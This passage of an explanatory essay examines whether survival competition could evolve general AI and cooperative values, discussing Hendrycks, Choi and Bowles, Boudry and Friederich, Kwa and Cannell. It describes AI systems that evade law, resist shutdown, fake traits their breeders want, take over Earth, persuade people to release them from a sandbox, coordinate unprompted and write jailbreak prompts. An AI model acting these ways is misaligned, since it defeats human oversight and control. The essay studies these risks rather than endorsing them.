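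Suppose an agent shares half its genes with each of two relatives and none with anyone else. While all three live, it gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points per step. If it dies and the relatives live on indefinitely, they contribute 1 point per step from then on. With γ = 0.9, the agent's final reward is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. If both relatives die with it, the final reward is zero.

This resembles inclusive fitness but counts copies of genes, whereas evolution changes how common genes are relative to each other. An agent therefore gains nothing directly from a rival's death, though it may gain indirectly because the rival's food becomes available to its family.

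Abrantes and colleagues tried a denser version of this reward in a world where agents gathered food, attacked each other and reproduced when they had stored enough. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone. Once they began to reproduce, relatives met more often and violence within families peaked, then fell as agents learned to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take some of their food. Average lifespan fell, but the population grew.

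This last behaviour is striking because nobody specified it. But the designers had written concern for relatives into the reward, and each agent could sense its kinship with the agents it saw. The agents therefore didn't have to learn to recognise relatives, only what to do with that information.

The researchers also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples many possible networks and moves towards those with the best scores. Agents trained with their method formed larger populations and lived longer than those trained with CMA-ES. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds in which rivals keep changing. It still supports the paper's main practical point that an algorithm that uses everything an agent does can learn more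 from each life than one that uses only the final score.

Abrantes and colleagues describe this reward as "given by God" and possible only in a simulation. A living animal can't count the copies of its genes in the world, so evolution had to produce hunger, fear and affection as rough substitutes. The simulated agents receive the reward directly, so they don't need to evolve these substitutes.

### Will engineers write the learning algorithm themselves?

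Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that evolution is the wrong model for how people will build general intelligence. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he describes evolution as an outer algorithm that designed an inner one, the brain, which then learns by itself. He thinks engineers will design the inner algorithm in evolution's place. In his preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime to training.

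One historical argument is that engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of simulated wings. Likewise, people invented the established learning algorithms, although automated searches tuned some of their settings.

Byrnes also argues that automated search works best for things that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels photographs, for example, runs in a fraction of a second but must encode what thousands of objects look like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and depend on fairly simple general principles, such as the idea that things seen once will probably appear again.

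The time each trial takes makes the problem worse. To find out whether a learning algorithm can reach human-level understanding, an evolution-like search would have to let it learn from scratch. Byrnes expects this to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. At one month each, only 120 trials could be run one after another in ten years. That might be enough to adjust a few settings, but not to discover an unfamiliar algorithm. Running many trials at once would help, but would require correspondingly more computing power.

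Byrnes's last argument is that an algorithm discovered by search inside a large neural network would run slowly, because it has to use the network's operations, mostly multiplying tables of numbers. Such a network could learn to sort a list, but it would sort far less efficiently than an ordinary sorting program. Byrnes thinks algorithms run this way could be many orders of magnitude slower.

### The bitter lesson and other replies

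A commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored the "bitter lesson". In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use increasing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and self-play was a large part of that success. Speech recognition and computer vision also improved when researchers stopped building their own ideas about sounds and shapes into their systems.

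Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first and then holds progress back. He recommends building in only the methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning.

Byrnes accepted this advice but didn't think it undermined his position. He reads the essay as saying that people should write algorithms that learn facts about the world, such as the value of a chess queen, instead of writing down those facts themselves. He pointed out that every success in the essay used an algorithm that people had written. So the bitter lesson is a good argument against supplying knowledge, but a weaker one against supplying a learning algorithm.

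A stronger reply is that search has already found learning procedures that nobody wrote. GPT-3 can read an article it has never seen and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Its programmers wrote the training method, but training produced the procedure the model uses to learn from the article. DeepMind's AdA also learned, through training, to use its memory to improve over repeated attempts at a task.

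Byrnes replied that this kind of learning doesn't go far enough. A person who studies linear algebra builds each idea on earlier ones, and he doubted that a network could do this without changing its weights. His opponents suggested that the network could keep notes in an external memory, an idea AI developers have since taken up. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues, treats an agent as a model together with its memory, tools and stored skills, and counts a change to any of these as evolution.

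Critics also questioned the speed penalty. One argued that designers can choose a network whose operations suit the hardware, and expected the remaining slowdown to be well under tenfold for any algorithm people care about. This critic agreed that weak progress in meta-learning had made a fully automated approach look harder. The estimate rose 100,000-fold, from about 10^28 operations to 10^33, but stayed far below Cotra's evolutionary anchor.

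A later experiment weakens Byrnes's argument from history. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a neural network to act as the learning rule for agents. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still chose the agents' networks, the general form of the rule and the games, so Byrnes could call this another search among options that people had laid out, though the set of options was large.

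If Byrnes is right, engineers would probably build general intelligence before survival competition produced it. That is reason enough for anyone who wants general intelligence as soon as possible not to wait for evolution. But his argument doesn't show that survival competition would fail, so it matters much less to someone who wants to know whether evolution could produce general intelligence.

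### What human text supplies

The most general AI systems are language models, which rely on a shortcut that neither Turing's child program nor Clune's algorithm requires. They learn from an enormous amount of human text, and developers then train them further on human examples, ratings and designed tasks.

Turing's point about channels helps explain why text is so valuable. The result of a two-player game, a win or a loss, carries about one bit of information. The self-play run in *SPIRAL* used about 51,000 samples of play, so the results carried at most about six kilobytes. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Even if it learned only one bit from each, that would be more than 37 gigabytes, about six million times as much. An agent can also learn by observing its world, but a world without people contains no explanations to learn from.

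Training on text also lets a system skip some of the steps that may have been hardest for evolution. Byrnes notes that early humans had little reason to share ideas unless others were listening, and little reason to listen unless others were sharing. A language model is trained on the writing of people who have been doing both for thousands of years. That writing describes tools, proofs and bargaining, and includes many arguments about when to cooperate.

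The resulting systems can do far more than the agents in the table. Zong and colleagues describe agents built on language models that answer questions by combining results from several searches, operate unfamiliar software and repair large codebases. Many of these agents also adapt to one another or to changing tasks, so they seem at first to support the survival argument.

The survey arranges such systems in three stages. In the first, only the agents change, as when one model learns to write prompts that get past another's safety training while the other learns to refuse them. In the second, the environment changes too. A program may write new tasks suited to the agent's current success rate, much as POET does with obstacle courses, or turn the agent's failures into new exercises. In the third, which is only beginning to appear, the system also revises how it makes and judges changes.

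Zong and colleagues describe this sequence as gradually removing human-engineered constraints. It does remove some of the human work of setting tasks and writing rewards. But the language models at the centre of the recent systems are trained on human text before the first stage begins, so a system could pass through all three stages and still depend on that text for most of its knowledge.

### When language models propose the mutations

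Some recent systems combine that knowledge with evolution directly. In ordinary digital evolution, mutations are random, and most are useless or harmful. If an improvement requires one particular line of 20 characters, and each character has 100 possible values, a random line would be right on average once in 10^40 attempts. A language model trained on millions of programs might write that line on its first try.

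In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions, shows some of them to a language model and asks for improvements. It then runs and scores the new versions and stores the better ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. It also found improvements to Google's own computing systems. The developers reported that performance fell when they removed the evolutionary part and asked the model to keep improving the original program, so selection added something the model couldn't provide alone.

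AlphaEvolve is very different from survival competition, though, because its programs don't copy themselves or compete for resources, and a person decides what counts as success. It is closer to Turing's experimenter, except that a language model suggests the changes and a scoring program evaluates them.

Digital Red Queen, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI presented in January 2026, restores competition between programs. It uses Core War, a 1980s game in which two programs share a simulated computer's memory and each tries to make the other crash. In every round, a language model evolves a new program to defeat all the earlier ones, which helps prevent cycling.

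Over many rounds, competition against a growing set of rivals made the new programs better at fighting human-written programs they had never met. This is fairly good evidence for part of premise 3, but the skill was limited to Core War.

Separate runs also tended towards similar behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues compare with convergent evolution in nature. All the runs used a language model trained on human text, which might explain the similarity. But the programs' code didn't converge in the same way as their behaviour, which suggests that the game itself favoured certain strategies. Repeating the experiment with random mutations would show whether evolution reaches the same strategies without the model's knowledge of programming, and how much longer it takes.

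## Would agents that evolved to cooperate with each other cooperate with people?

Agents that evolved in a simulated world to share food, keep bargains and punish cheats would never have met a human, so selection could not have favoured or opposed kindness to people. How they treated people would depend on what triggered their cooperation.

The mechanisms that support cooperation all depend on who the partner is. A person shares no ancestry with an evolved program, so kinship could not support even a small favour. Reciprocity works only if the partner can give enough back. If a person's help saves an agent 0.1 units of effort each time they meet, the agent gains nothing by doing favours that each take 1 unit. Punishment deters an agent only if the partner can harm it.

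Evolved habits sometimes extend to outsiders. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks because a begging chick in the nest is usually their own, and many people love their pets. Agents that evolved to help anyone who asked might help people too. But the more intelligent the agents were, the more easily they could distinguish people from other agents.

### Altruism and war

Cooperation within a group can also evolve together with hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled how this might have happened in early humans. They call the combination parochial altruism, where "parochial" means hostile to other groups and "altruism" means helping one's own group even though it leaves the helper worse off.

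The simulation has 20 groups of 26 individuals. One gene makes an individual altruistic or selfish, and another makes it parochial or tolerant. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pot that its whole group shares, and less than 0.001 of that comes back to it. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group. So selection within a group works against both altruism and parochialism. Group size is fixed, which removes the advantage altruistic groups would otherwise get from growing faster.

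War changes the outcome. Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) sets out the rules. Here *D* is the difference between the two groups' fractions of parochial altruists, who do all the fighting:

1. A meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − *t*₁*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the fractions of each group that are tolerant.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability *D*.
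3. The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½*D*. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. Fighters on both sides die with a fixed probability, normally 14%. If one side loses, a fraction 2.5*D* of its survivors die too, and the winners' offspring take the empty places.

If parochial altruists make up 80% of one group and 50% of another, at least 90% of the groups' meetings turn hostile, and 30% of the hostile meetings become wars. The stronger group wins 65% of these wars, and each defeat kills 75% of the losing side's survivors.

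Every run starts with tolerant, selfish individuals. Over many generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states:

| | Mostly tolerant and selfish | Mostly parochial and altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists | 4% | About two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | About three-quarters |

The main result is that neither altruism nor parochialism could have succeeded alone, but they can evolve together. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so parochial altruists mostly fight groups that have fewer of them. When they win, the benefits go largely to other parochial altruists. The pattern of wars therefore produces another form of assortment. This doesn't require implausibly many deaths, since war kills 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of one estimate for early humans.

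Individuals would do better if everyone were tolerant and selfish than if everyone were a parochial altruist. Peaceful meetings would bring each tolerant, selfish individual 0.026 per generation, while each parochial altruist would gain only 0.01 from the shared pot after subtracting its contribution.

Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found such genes in humans, and that teaching can redirect or override parochialism. They also left out other ways altruism could spread, so cooperative agents need not be warlike. But if agents evolved in competing groups, their generosity to one another would be poor evidence of how they would treat an outsider.

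### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AI systems that companies and governments develop. He argues that natural selection already applies to these systems because they vary, developers copy features of the successful ones, and some spread more widely than others. He expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to generally outperform one that must never break it, because it has more options. He also argues that if some developers built altruistic AIs, less altruistic AIs would outcompete those systems.

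*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since it includes helping people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret, which reduces human control. An AI could be selfish in this sense while cooperating fully with other AIs.

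Hendrycks thinks AIs may well cooperate with each other, but that the same mechanisms would leave people out:

- **Reciprocity:** People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Far more capable AIs might have as little reason to cooperate with people.
- **Kin selection:** AIs would favour other AIs. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and he points to how we treat cows.
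- **Group selection:** Groups made up only of AIs would do better than mixed groups unless the humans contributed something.

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so the point about reciprocity isn't conclusive. But if people couldn't defend what they owned, a powerful agent might gain more by taking it than by trading for it.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AIs would be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. He thinks each of these may be true, but that betting humanity's future on all three would be folly.

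In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many agents under test had coordinated with one another without being told to. Copies of one trained model are poor evidence about evolved cooperation, though their coordination might resemble the cooperation Hendrycks expects. They have the same weights and often similar instructions, so they are likely to pursue compatible goals and interpret messages in the same way. They also learned about teamwork from human text. Most importantly, an agent in such a test doesn't leave more descendants by helping or cheating the others, so selection has not had to overcome defection. Even if it had, cooperation would evolve most easily among identical copies, like the cells of a body.

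### Dogs and feral animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, which tends to produce selfishness.

For them, the important question is who controls reproduction. People may kill a dog that attacks them, or keep it from breeding, so competition among dogs can favour meekness. Similarly, developers decide which AIs to release, copy or abandon. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign large parts of a system at once, which makes AI development even less like the gradual evolution of wild animals.

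Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition needn't favour dangerous products either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. But farmers didn't need to know about DNA to breed crops for thousands of years. A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, though, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

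However, Boudry and Friederich agree that selection could produce dominant agents that resisted being switched off if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing time and money. But they don't think every loss of control would lead to this, because intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

This exception applies to the survival proposal almost exactly. If fitness is endogenous, the designer has deliberately given up the breeder's role, so the agents are feral from the start, though confined to a simulation. Sutskever seems to have recognised the danger. *The Selfish Machine* opens with a remark from interviews he gave between 2016 and 2019, around the time he was promoting self-play. He warned that if people didn't program AGIs correctly, natural selection would favour those that "prioritize their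 own survival above all else".

A designer could try to domesticate the agents later, but an intelligent agent that wanted to survive might work out which traits its breeders wanted and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a reasonable answer for AIs that people have bred from the beginning, but it doesn't apply to agents that have already evolved a strong drive to survive.

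### Recreating the origins of human values

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, considers a more ambitious plan in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, in case nobody can find a way to give an AI human values directly. Human evolution produced those values once, so simulating a similar process might produce something close to them again.

Simulating all of human evolution would take too much computing power, so researchers would first identify the features that mattered most for values. Kwa's examples include pair-bonding and the ability to learn what others are thinking by questioning them. Researchers would build as many of these features as they could into a series of training worlds. As the agents approached human ability, researchers might breed them for traits such as caution and concern for others. The agents would then become superintelligent, leave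 the simulation and take over Earth before anyone built a worse AI.

Many AI safety researchers think that leaving one important value out of an AI's goals could ruin the result, and the plan depends on values being less fragile than that. Kwa accepts that the researchers may be right about a list of values, but suggests the process that produced those values may tolerate small changes. He thinks reproducing fewer than 100 features of human evolution might be enough to get half the value of an AI that pursued what people would want after long reflection.

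After about 25 hours of thought, he gave the plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. He thinks the biggest problem is the amount of computation it would need. Developers might agree to use the plan if it needed three times as much computation as building an AI without human values, but perhaps not if it needed 1,000 times as much.

Readers raised several other objections:

- **A low standard:** One thought the result might be no better than a violent, hot-tempered human who had grown up on an alien planet. If that counted as success, easier methods might succeed too.
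- **Later competition:** The same reader pointed out that after the agents left the simulation, competition could favour AIs without their social instincts.
- **Crude substitutes:** Another argued that if researchers replaced genes, childhood and the ancestral environment with cheaper versions, they would just be training a network to do things that seemed nice.
- **Human disagreement:** People with similar backgrounds disagree about basic questions, such as whether simulated minds matter morally, so even a close copy of human evolution might not settle them.

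If conflict between groups helped to produce human altruism, as Choi and Bowles's model suggests, agents might not evolve altruism in a simulation without such conflict. Including it, however, might also make them hostile to outsiders.

One commenter thought the plan was far more complicated than necessary and suggested that most human values may emerge from repeated positive-sum games, in which cooperation increases the total payoff. Agents that played enough of them might come to dislike defection and treat others as they would like to be treated. The commenter thought respect for weaker creatures was an exception, and proposed a game in which each player might be either a human or an animal in any round.

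That exception is the most important case, because people would be the weaker side. Suppose the stronger player can give up 1 point to give the weaker player 3. If the roles never change, the stronger player only loses by helping. If chance assigns the roles each round, two players who always help gain an average of 1 point each per round, so repeated play can support helping the weaker player. Once the agents met people, however, the roles would stop changing. The agents would keep helping only if it had become a habit that no longer depended on the roles changing.

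### Testing for altruism

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes testing agents in simulated worlds before release. The agents have brain-like networks and begin with a selfish drive for "empowerment", or influence over their own future. As they grow up, they learn to predict what others want. Their designers connect these predictions to the agents' own goals, so that by adulthood they should want to help others. Cannell draws on how evolution produced empathy but doesn't plan to rely on blind evolution.

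The agents would live in closed worlds where they had to cooperate and compete to survive. In the final test, one agent would gain enough power to decide the fate of its world. It could give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or keep power forever at their expense. Human judges would score its behaviour and could inspect its thoughts, but the agents would never see the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

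The test works only if the agents don't know about it. Cannell would keep them ignorant of computers and replace technology with magic. He would also avoid religions with a moral judgement after death, because an agent that expected a reward in heaven would have a selfish reason to behave well.

Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) calls the proposal very interesting and potentially important for AI alignment. But some selfish designs could also pass such a test, perhaps 5% of them, so researchers would need to test each promising design in many different worlds.

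The main criticism is that the simulated worlds contain no people. A parochial altruist might die for companions it grew up with and still not care about humans. A harder test would make the winner choose whether to revive its enemies, but those enemies would still be agents like itself.

Adding people would make the test more relevant, but it would also give the agents more clues about the outside world and more chances to persuade someone to let them out. Cannell would allow some careful human participation, especially to guide the first agents, but he considers it risky to let people join as ordinary players.
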